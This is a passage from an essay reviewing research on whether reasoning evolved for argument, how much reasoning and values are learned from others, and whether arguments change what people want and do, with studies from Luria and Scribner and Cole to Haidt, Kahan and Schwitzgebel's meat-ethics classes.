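3. Skeptic may ask why it follows, or look for a *counterexample*, which is a situation in which the premises are true but the new statement is false.
4. They continue until Prover reaches her conclusion or Skeptic finds a step that fails.

This would explain several peculiar features of deduction. People reason from premises they do not believe because Skeptic grants those premises only for the sake of discussion. The conclusion must follow without exception because Skeptic needs only one counterexample to win. Proofs proceed in small, clear steps because Skeptic must understand each one. The two are opponents, but they also cooperate, since Skeptic must accept a good step and Prover should want to explain as well as to win.

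A written proof has no Skeptic to interrupt it, so the writer has to anticipate her objections. Similarly, to see why the 7 matters in Wason's task, a person has to ask, as Skeptic would, whether there might be a vowel behind it. In a group, another member may ask that question.

History gives the account some support. Dutilh Novaes traces deduction to the debates of ancient Greece, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Aristotle defined deduction as a kind of discourse. According to the encyclopedia, Western thinkers mostly treated reasoning and argument as the same thing until the modern era, when Descartes and others began to regard reasoning as private. But even if deduction began in debate, a mathematician working alone is not necessarily debating, since imagining a sceptic may be only one of several ways to find a mistake.

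Dutilh Novaes agrees with Mercier and Sperber that dialogue is important, but she regards deduction as a cultural invention. Her account therefore explains little about why reasoning evolved. It fits better with the claim that abstract reasoning is a taught skill.

### Do autistic people reason with less bias?

If people reason in a biased way because they want to influence or impress others, those with weaker social motives might be less biased. Some researchers have looked to autistic people for evidence because an influential 2012 theory by Coralie Chevallier and colleagues holds that autistic people find social contact less rewarding.

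In 2008 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Most people gamble more when the sure option is described as losing part of a sum than when it is described as keeping the rest, but the wording affected the autistic participants less. In 2017 George Farmer, Simon Baron-Cohen and William Skylark asked people to choose between two products shown alongside a third that was clearly worse than one of them. Adding such an option usually makes the product that beats it more popular, but it influenced autistic adults less.

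The second result is more relevant to the argumentative theory, because an inferior alternative gives people an easy reason to offer for their choice. In their commentary, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb report that this effect is stronger when people expect to justify their choice to others. However, neither experiment tested whether autistic people favour their own side when they look for arguments.

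Other research has found no general difference between autistic and non-autistic people in how much they rely on intuition and deliberation. In *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (2022), Emily Taylor, Punit Shah and colleagues compared the two groups using questionnaires and problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The two groups performed similarly, so any reduction in bias may be limited to particular tasks.

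The assumption that autistic people lack social motivation is also doubtful. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argued in 2019 that researchers had misread behaviour such as avoiding eye contact. Many autistic people say that they want friends but find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting. If these reports are accurate, a weaker desire for company cannot explain why autistic people were less biased in some experiments. They may instead pay more attention to the details of each option and less to how someone presents it.

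Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about why reasoning evolved. A person with no interest in winning arguments could still have inherited an ability that evolved for winning them, along with its biases.

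## How much of reasoning and of wanting is learned from other people?

The formation claim is that people may inherit an ability to give and judge reasons but still need years of teaching before they can follow an abstract argument. Goals raise a similar question, since nobody is born wanting to win at chess or to share money equally.

### From argument to reflection

Vygotsky believed that children learn to think by doing to themselves what other people first did with them. Vygotsky (1931), in *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, used pointing as an example:

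1. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and his hand hangs in the air.
2. His mother sees what he wants and fetches it.
3. The baby starts to make the movement for her benefit, and it shrinks from a grasp into a point. He is the last to learn what his own gesture means.

Vygotsky thought that every higher mental function, including voluntary attention, concepts and the will, develops first between people and then within the child. Adults direct a child with words, and later she uses words to direct herself. Children also argue with one another before they can weigh reasons alone, and Vygotsky agreed with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget that reflection is a kind of internal argument.

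In *The Problem of the Cultural Development of the Child*, Vygotsky credited a child's development partly to natural growth and partly to learning "cultural methods of reasoning". An older child may remember more than a younger one because her brain has matured, or because she has learned a better way of remembering.

The idea that pointing begins as failed reaching has not held up well. In 1996 Fabia Franco and George Butterworth reported that babies reached for things they wanted but pointed mainly to share their interest in something. Watching children is also a poor way to test the general claim, because one ability can appear before another without producing it. Comparing people who have had different teaching is more informative.

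### White bears

In the early 1930s Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria travelled to villages and nomad camps in Soviet Central Asia, where the government was collectivising farms and opening schools. *Cultural Differences in Thinking* describes his interviews with five groups of people, ranging from women in remote villages who could not read to women who had entered a teachers' college after two or three years of study. His team talked to people in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the problems as if they were riddles.

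Luria told one 37-year-old villager that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. He then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that there were different sorts of bears. When he heard the problem again, he said he had only seen a black one, and that each place has its own animals. Luria asked what the words implied. The man replied that only someone who had been there could say, though a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it could be believed. A young Uzbek listening said that, going by Luria's words, the bears must be white. The villager did not change his mind and said, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

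The villager was reasoning even when he refused to draw the conclusion Luria wanted. He held that only people who have seen the bears can say what colour they are, and he had not seen them, so he could not say. This applies a general rule to a particular case, just as the bear problem does. But he believed his own rule and had only a stranger's word for Luria's. Mercier and Sperber, who think listeners evolved to be wary of unsupported claims, would find his caution sensible.

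Distrust was only part of Luria's explanation. He also thought that people without schooling took a general premise as a remark about one particular case, and so heard an argument as three unrelated sentences. When he asked people to repeat a problem about whether gold rusts, one of them turned the premises into separate questions. Someone who understood the argument and merely doubted it could probably have repeated it better.

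People with some education drew the conclusions at once. But many of them had also helped to run collective farms, where they planned work and dealt with strangers, so Luria could not tell how much their schooling mattered. Those without schooling reasoned well about practical matters. Some of them at first refused to say whether cotton could grow in cold, damp England, but when Luria pressed them to go by his words alone, they agreed that it could not. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) mentions later evidence that unschooled people find such problems much easier if the researcher sets them in an imaginary world. School may therefore teach people when to reason from a premise they are given more than how to do it.

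### Reading without school

Most people learn to read at school, so it is hard to know whether reading itself changes how they think. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the effects of reading from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it without schools or professional teachers, and used it mostly for letters and records, such as lists of who had given what at a funeral.

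The researchers tested more than 700 adults. People with more schooling did better on sorting and verbal reasoning, but people who knew the Vai script did no better than people who could not read. In one of Scribner and Cole's experiments with syllogisms (problems like the one about the bears), the share of answers that relied on the premises was 27 per cent among people who could not read, 29 per cent among readers of the Vai script and 50 per cent among people who had learned to read at school (Kurvers, 2017).

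Knowing the script did improve a few skills. Letter-writers were much better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, perhaps because they were used to telling distant readers what they needed to know. They often began by saying what kind of game it was, as a good Vai letter-writer begins by stating the letter's subject. Vai writing has no gaps between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Experienced readers were better than others at understanding recorded sentences that had been broken into syllables.

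Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy improves the particular skills people practise, not abstract thought in general. They acknowledged that literacy might have wider effects in a society that used writing in more varied ways. Some people who could not read also scored highly on every kind of test, and neither school nor literacy was necessary for doing well. This is evidence against the strongest version of the formation claim.

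### What a year of school adds

Since nobody assigned the Vai to schools at random, those who reasoned well may simply have stayed longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates, from research on more than 600,000 people, that tried to rule this out. On the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, they estimated the effect of one extra year of education in three ways:

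- **1.2 points**, from studies that followed people over many years and allowed for how well they had scored before their schooling diverged.
- **2.1 points**, from changes in the law that kept pupils in school for longer. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, and different districts made the change at different times.
- **5.2 points**, from comparisons of children on either side of the cut-off birthday for starting school, allowing for the small difference in age.

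The largest figure is the least useful guide to lasting effects. The children in those comparisons were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that followed them into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered school subjects, and the effect was larger on those tests (6.2 points) than on the rest (3.8). Nobody knows whether the gains add up over successive years, so we cannot multiply any of these figures by twelve to find the effect of a whole education.

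Higher scores could mean that school improves general intelligence, or that it improves several specific skills that the tests use. Most of the research was consistent with either explanation. In 2015 Ritchie and two colleagues studied about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took more tests at about 70. The results fitted an effect on specific skills better than an effect on general intelligence.

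### Following a rule for its own sake

School might improve mental control, which psychologists call executive function. It includes holding information in mind and switching from one rule to another. In a standard test, a child sorts pictures by colour and then has to sort the same pictures by shape. Most three-year-olds in countries with universal schooling keep sorting by colour, and nearly all five-year-olds switch. Psychologists have often treated this change as a normal stage of brain growth.

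Kroupin and colleagues gave this and similar tests to 283 children. Some lived in Britain, and some were Tsimane children in Bolivia, who often did not share a language with their teachers. The others came from closely related groups in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, where some children attended good schools and others had never been to school. Among children over ten, these proportions kept to the old rule:

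| | Did not switch |
|---|---|
| British children | none |
| Schooled Kunene children | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane children | 6 of 31 |
| Unschooled Kunene children | 7 of 20 |

At least 90 per cent of each group had sorted correctly by the first rule, so few children had misunderstood the task. The researchers also point out that ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. It is hard to believe that a third of them have less mental control than a British five-year-old. The Kunene children have much less practice in following a rule that serves no purpose and then dropping it because an adult says so. Luria's bear problem required something similar, as did the philosophy class in which the student accepted premises for the sake of discussion.

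Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the same data and found that scores rose with age even among the unschooled children. Schooled children with higher scores also tended to do better at mathematics and reading, often even after he allowed for years of schooling. The tests therefore seem to measure more than time in a classroom. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, accept that mental control can be both universal and shaped by culture. They add that mathematics, like sorting cards, involves handling arbitrary rules, so they would expect children who do well at one to do well at the other.

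The other critics, Mazzaferro and colleagues, objected that tests designed for Western children cannot properly measure mental control elsewhere. Kroupin and colleagues answer that a child who herds animals today may start school next year and then face demands much like those of the tests. This is a good reason to use the tests, as long as nobody takes a low score to mean that a child lacks self-control in general.

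### Is understanding other minds a taught skill?

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes much further than Luria. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that people learn some of their basic mental equipment from others, including *mind-reading*, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants. She compares it to reading print. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read, but people who learn to read develop specialised brain areas for it, so a specialised ability in adults need not be inborn. On her account, babies inherit an interest in faces and voices and a powerful general capacity to learn, and adults then teach them about minds by talking about what people think and feel.

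The usual test of mind-reading is a story in which a girl puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and somebody moves it to a drawer while she is away. From about the age of four, most children say that she will look in the cupboard, where she believes it still is. Deaf children whose parents do not sign tend to pass such tests years later than those whose parents do, presumably because they have had fewer conversations.

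In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported a study of deaf adults in Nicaragua who, as children, had created a new sign language with few signs for mental states. These adults did worse on a picture version of the test than younger signers, who had grown up with a richer form of the language. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better.

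Nativists, who think that the basis of mind-reading is inborn, rely on experiments with infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person with a false belief about where an object was searched in the right place, as though this surprised them. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review many experiments in which infants seem to respond to what people want, know and wrongly believe. These infants were too young for anyone to have explained beliefs to them.

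Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of these results. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* describes a series of failures to confirm that two-year-olds look in advance to where a mistaken person will search. Many laboratories then worked together on the simpler question of whether toddlers' eye movements distinguish a person who knows where something is from one who does not. According to *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the eye movements of 703 adults made this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers did not.

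Some new evidence also supports the nativist side. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, nine-month-olds' pupils widened more when an object turned up where it really was than when it turned up where another person wrongly believed it to be, so they seemed to expect it where the other person did. This is difficult for Heyes to explain because nobody teaches nine-month-olds about beliefs. But a baby who takes on another person's view of the scene may not yet realise that it differs from her own, and she can't understand false belief until she does. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists other simple explanations of the infant experiments, such as a rule that people go to where they last saw something.

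The case that infants fully understand belief is therefore weaker than it looked in 2016. Failing to find this understanding does not prove that infants lack it, since *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* warns that current methods have flaws that larger samples cannot fix. Heyes's evidence shows that conversation helps people understand beliefs, but a child who learns the word "think" must already notice something the word can refer to.

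### Growing up in an institution

Vygotsky included the will among the mental functions that first develop through interaction with other people. If he was right, children who grow up without steady care should differ in what they want as well as in how they think. Researchers cannot deprive children of care to test this, but in 2000 tens of thousands of Romanian children were already living in state institutions, where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after large groups.

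Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah recruited 136 of these children in Bucharest, aged between six months and two and a half years. They placed half of them, chosen at random, with foster families whom the project had trained and paid. The city had almost no foster care at the time. The other children stayed in the ordinary system, but the researchers did not stop them from leaving, and many later moved to families too. The study therefore probably underestimates the benefits of foster care.

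At three and a half, 49 per cent of the children in the foster group were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18 per cent of the group that had stayed in ordinary care and 65 per cent of children who had always lived with their own families. Children from the institutions were also far more likely than family-raised children to walk off with a stranger who came to the door. They were friendly, but many did not seem to want any one person more than others. At 18, the foster group scored about nine IQ points higher than the ordinary-care group.

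Random assignment makes genes and early illness unlikely explanations for these differences. The foster children gained conversation and toys as well as affection, so it is harder to say which part of family life was responsible. Mammals may have an inborn drive for company, but the trial is strong evidence that children need lasting care to turn that drive into love for a particular person. It does not show that parents choose what their children will value.

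### What counts as a fair share

Comparisons between societies are more informative about the content of goals. In the *ultimatum game*, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, who does not know who made the offer. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. If both players wanted only money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible. University students in rich countries typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and often reject offers below 20 per cent.

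In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies using the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. The Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26 per cent on average, and only one person rejected an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there obliges a person to repay it, perhaps at an awkward time.

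Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside their families. A whale hunt needs a large crew and precise rules for dividing the catch, while a Machiguenga family can produce most of what it needs alone. Individual differences such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict offers within a society, which suggests that people were following something they shared with their neighbours.

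A generous offer can have a selfish motive, since someone who wants only money should offer nearly half if they expect others to reject low offers. Researchers can remove this motive with the *dictator game*, in which the second player must accept whatever the first gives. In 2010 Henrich's group reported that people in societies with more market trade gave more in this game too. Players may also carry over the rules of a familiar situation. When the Orma of Kenya played a game in which people contribute to a common pot, they named it after their own collections for schools and roads. If so, the games may reveal more about which rules people follow when someone hands them money than about what they want in general.

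Studies of children make learning a more likely explanation. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues reported on 326 children from six societies who could give up a reward so that another child would get one too. The youngest children behaved similarly in all six societies. In middle childhood, children's choices started to become more like those of the adults around them.

### Making a demand one's own

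People may follow a norm for years without caring about it. *Self-determination theory*, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, describes how an outside demand can become a person's own. The student who later gave up meat may have gone through its four forms of motivation after her parents scolded her for kicking the dog:

1. **External:** she leaves the dog alone because she does not want another scolding.
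2. **Introjected:** she leaves it alone when nobody is watching, because she would feel guilty.
3. **Identified:** she thinks that hurting animals is wrong and agrees with the rule.
4. **Integrated:** the rule fits with the rest of what she cares about, and she thinks of herself as someone who is kind to animals.

Deci and Ryan distinguish all four from intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. They think people adopt demands as their own more easily when those demands meet three basic needs: to feel that their actions are their own, to feel competent, and to feel close to others.

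In 1994 Deci and colleagues tested part of this by asking people to do a very dull task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. The experimenters gave some people a reason for doing it, acknowledged that it was boring, or avoided words such as "must". They then left each person alone and watched whether they carried on. People who received at least two of these kinds of support carried on for longer, and those who carried on longest also tended to say the task was worthwhile. Among people who received less support, those who carried on tended to value the task less, as if they were acting out of guilt.

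An experiment lasting less than an hour cannot show how children acquire lifelong values, and most of the other evidence comes from questionnaires. Psychologists disagree about whether the forms of motivation are steps on one scale. In 2014 Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné found that people's answers fitted separate kinds of motivation better than a single scale. Still, giving a reason was one of the things that helped people accept a demand. If people accept a demand partly because they see a point in it, learning a goal from others can itself involve reasoning.

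### Learning to see reasons

The philosophers John McDowell and Alasdair MacIntyre deny that upbringing is an alternative to reason, although the origin claim treats it as one, along with biology. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that children are born as animals and become able to respond to reasons by growing up in a language and a tradition. He calls the result *second nature*. On his view, reasons are there to be seen, but a person needs the right education to see them, much as a listener needs training to hear how a fugue fits together. The training explains why the listener hears the structure, but it does not follow that she invented it.

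Williams held that Owen Wingrave could have only those reasons he could reach from what he already cared about. McDowell replied in a 1995 paper that a person might come to see a real reason in some other way, such as through a better upbringing or a conversion.

But Owen's relatives could say the same. They brought him up to see the glory of a soldier's life, and in their view he failed to learn. McDowell has no neutral test to settle who is right. He thinks people can examine any part of their outlook using the rest, like sailors repairing a ship at sea. Owen can do this, for instance by using the courage his family admires to stand up to them. But a tradition that taught its children only obedience would give them very little to criticise it with, and McDowell's account gives outsiders no argument that such people would have to accept.

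MacIntyre is more specific about how teaching can lead to independence. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines a bright seven-year-old who wants sweets but does not want to learn chess. An adult gives him sweets for playing, and more if he wins. As long as he plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat. With luck, he comes to enjoy the analysis and competition that chess makes possible, and then cheating would defeat only himself. The adult's bribes have led him to a final goal that he could not have understood at the start.

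In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre extends this to practical reasoning in general. Small children want to please the people they depend on. To reason for themselves, they have to learn to stand back from their desires and ask whether acting on them would be good. MacIntyre therefore thinks a good parent teaches her children that they will please her by doing what is best, whether or not it pleases her. He adds that adults still need friends and colleagues to notice mistakes they would rather not see.

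A defender of the origin claim can reply that the child's idea of what is best also came from his teachers. MacIntyre would agree, but he would not think this makes the child's judgement any less his own. A boy who learned from his father how to look for weaknesses in a chess opening may one day see for himself that his father's favourite opening loses a pawn.

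## Do arguments change what people want and do?

The argument that the student heard in class before she gave up meat may have changed only a belief, for instance by teaching her how farms keep pigs. It may have changed her means to an old goal, if she had always disliked cruelty and now saw that buying meat supported it. Or it may have given her a new final goal, so that she began to care about pigs for their own sake. Hume could accept that arguments change beliefs and means, but rationalists think they can change final goals too. Most experiments measure opinions, purchases or gifts, which could change in all three cases.

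Some psychologists doubt that arguments change much at all.

### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that a person who reasons about right and wrong is usually like a lawyer defending a client, not a judge weighing the evidence. His *social intuitionist model* has six links. Suppose Anna and her friend Ben hear about a neighbour who had a healthy dog put down because it bored him.

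1. **Intuitive judgement:** the act seems wrong to Anna at once, without any effort.
2. **Post hoc reasoning:** when someone asks her why, she looks for arguments that support the judgement she has already made.
3. **Reasoned persuasion:** she gives these arguments to Ben. If they work, it is because they set off a new intuition in him, not because their logic compels him.
4. **Social persuasion:** Ben may come to agree just because Anna is his friend.
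5. **Reasoned judgement:** Ben may reason his way to a conclusion that goes against his first intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak.
6. **Private reflection:** Ben may imagine himself in the neighbour's place, or the dog's, and have a new intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgements, so in his model reasoning changes these judgements mainly when people talk to one another. He offered the model as a plausible account of how people judge, not of how they should.

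Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a study using a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to make love once, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues discussed the story with 31 students, and the interviewer challenged each reason the students gave for condemning it. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer would point to the contraception. The share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was all right rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others said they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

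### Did the students have reasons?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people did not believe the story's happy ending. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer any bad consequences (20).

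The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had done. Twenty-one disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These 15 looked dumbfounded, but all 21 still could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 accepted that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done.

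In a third experiment, only 14 of 53 students accepted both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of them had said the siblings' behaviour was all right. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict but could not defend it.

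Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53. This makes it look rarer than it is, because 39 of the 53 had a reason to disapprove and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. The ten students who approved are better evidence, since they had no reason to condemn the siblings and did not condemn them. Haidt could reply that people who feel no revulsion find the happy ending easier to believe. The timing allows for this, because the students gave their verdicts four weeks before the researchers asked what they believed. Royzman and colleagues also accept that people who think an act is wrong may infer that it does harm.

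An experiment described in *Moral Dumbfounding* favours Haidt's view. He and Fredrik Bjorklund reported that a distracting task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. If conscious reasoning had produced those judgements, the distraction should have affected them. Haidt's team never published the original interviews in a journal, but in 2023 Cillian McHugh and colleagues provided further evidence for the effect of distraction.

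The philosopher Peter Railton argued against Haidt in 2014 that an intuition can be a rational response even if the person cannot explain it. He described feeling as part of a system that learns from experience what is dangerous and what is valuable. If a brother and sister played Russian roulette for fun and the gun did not go off, most people would still say they had acted badly. Julie and Mark also took a serious risk and got lucky. Someone who senses the risk but cannot put it into words may look dumbfounded to an interviewer who asks only about the outcome.

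Joshua May, who used Roberta's boycott to question the Humean theory, defended a similar view in his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*. He argued that moral judgements depend mainly on inferences, many of them unconscious, such as whether a person meant to do harm. If disgust drove these judgements, a foul smell in the room should make people much harsher. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of dozens of experiments on whether disgust has this effect. They found a very small effect, which disappeared when they adjusted for unpublished studies that had found no effect.

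These replies make a good case that moral intuitions are more intelligent than Haidt suggests, but they are a better defense of inference than of reasoning. A person who feels uneasy in response to a real danger has made a good inference without considering an argument, and Railton's account does not imply that an argument would change her mind.

### Skin cream and handguns

If people reason like lawyers, they should do so most in politics, where they have a side to defend. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that motivated reasoning has limits, because people must be able to justify what they want to believe in a way they think would convince an impartial observer. This suggests that people who are good at finding justifications could be more biased than others.

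The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this idea with 1,111 Americans, in an experiment they first circulated in 2013. Some participants saw these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The largest number is 223, so the cream seems to work. But the right comparison is between proportions:

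- With the cream, 223 of 298 patients got better, or **75 per cent**.
- Without it, 107 of 128 got better, or **84 per cent**.

Patients did better without the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings in half of the tables of each kind, so the numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Everyone also took a short test of skill with numbers.

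When the table was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others, whatever their politics. When it was about guns, they did better mainly if the right answer fitted their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, compared with a gap of 25 points among less numerate people. Kahan argued that people accept the tempting answer if they like it, and use their skill to look for another if they don't.

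However, motivation may not be the cause. In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that people on opposite sides also start with different beliefs. A man who thinks he has good evidence that gun bans reduce crime may check a table that seems to show the opposite only because he wants the truth, as a chemist would check a surprising reading.

The finding about skill has also been hard to repeat. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman tried in 2017 and did not find that highly numerate people were more biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample representative of Americans. These results count against the claim that skill worsens the bias, but people may still be biased.

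Pennycook and Rand think that people often believe political falsehoods because they are not paying attention. In their 2019 study, 3,446 people judged true and false headlines and solved problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Those who did better on the problems were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones favoured their own party. If people mainly used reasoning to defend their side, the better reasoners should have been more likely to believe those false headlines. The following year, Pennycook and Rand worked with Bence Bago on a study that asked people for a quick answer and then let them reconsider. After reconsidering, people were less likely to believe false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured.

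False headlines are often absurd, so a moment's thought may be enough to reject them. A bad argument about gun control is much harder to see through, and partisans may put more effort into defending it. Inattention is therefore a good explanation for why people believe absurd headlines, but a less convincing one for why informed people disagree about policy for decades.

### A class about meat

The effect of arguments on behaviour is harder to measure, because people's reports of their own behaviour are unreliable. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem by looking at students' receipts. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had suggested that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

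Researchers divided 1,332 students on four philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Peter Singer about giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic. A week or so later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers could match campus food purchases to 495 of the students, and found that those in the meat group had started to buy less meat.

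Students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but in each group only 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Singer's article apparently did not make students more critical of luxury, since the charity group was slightly less inclined than the meat group to plan to avoid spending large sums on luxuries.

All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example. Some may also have reacted to the video, which showed factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly meat-eating assistants. Every class read Rachels's article, but only half the discussion groups watched the film. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking the courses. The share of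 purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat changed as follows in the two experiments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment, with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment, without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment, no class | 52% | 53% |

The small drop without the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included cheaper purchases, the share fell from 30 to 25 per cent without the film, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Only 113 students in the classes had usable receipts, so the experiment was too small to show how much the film added. Opinions changed just as much without the film. Overall, the share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent.

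Students' meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether their teaching assistant ate meat or was a vegetarian. But students probably influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, they could anonymously pledge to avoid meat from factory farms for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across groups. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had already concluded from the first experiment that it was unclear which part of the teaching had changed students' behaviour.

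The evidence that the argument changed students' diets would be stronger if those it convinced had changed most. After the class, 20 per cent of purchases by students who thought eating such meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26 per cent among the rest, a small difference for people who disagree about whether the food is wrong to eat. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found a wider gap between intention and action in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*. Their 20-minute film greatly changed what people said they intended to eat, but not what they ate.

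But the change can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students in California a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. In the first year of data, the students' meat purchases fell by about four percentage points and then gradually recovered. When the researchers examined more than 100,000 meals over three years, however, they found a reduction of 5.6 points with no sign of recovery.

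### Arguments, stories and money

Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, compared arguments with stories. In one experiment, one group read a story about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whose family worked as slaves in a sand mine until a charity helped to free them. A second group read Singer's argument that if you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, you ought to do it, and that giving to an effective charity lets you do this. A third group read both, and a fourth read a passage from a school physics book. Everyone then had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided how much of it to give away if they won.

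In one experiment in Schwitzgebel's *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* (2022), people who read either a physics passage or a philosophical argument offered to donate about $4. People who read a story offered about a dollar more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. Across all the experiments, every story raised donations, but only some arguments did.

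Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest to find a better argument. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, told readers that $25 could save a child in a poor country from going blind, and asked how much they would give to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that five of the most promising entries raised donations by about a dollar out of ten. A second experiment tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people. Arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described what a gift would achieve, or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Appeals to the equal worth of all people were less closely linked to giving.

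That pattern is easier to explain if the arguments changed how people pursued their final goals than if they changed the goals themselves. Someone who already wants to help children gives more readily when she learns that helping costs little. If the arguments had made people impartial, as Singer thinks reasoning can, we would expect the appeal to equal worth to matter more.

An argument can sometimes do about as well as an emotional appeal. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, asked people how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a charity working on global poverty. Among the 975 Americans analyzed, those who saw no appeal offered $36 on average, those who read a version of Singer's argument offered $42, and those who saw an appeal with a photograph of a child offered $46. The difference between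 the argument and the photograph could be due to chance, but the evidence that the argument alone had any effect was fairly weak. Combining the two did not clearly help.

### Facts and conspiracy theories

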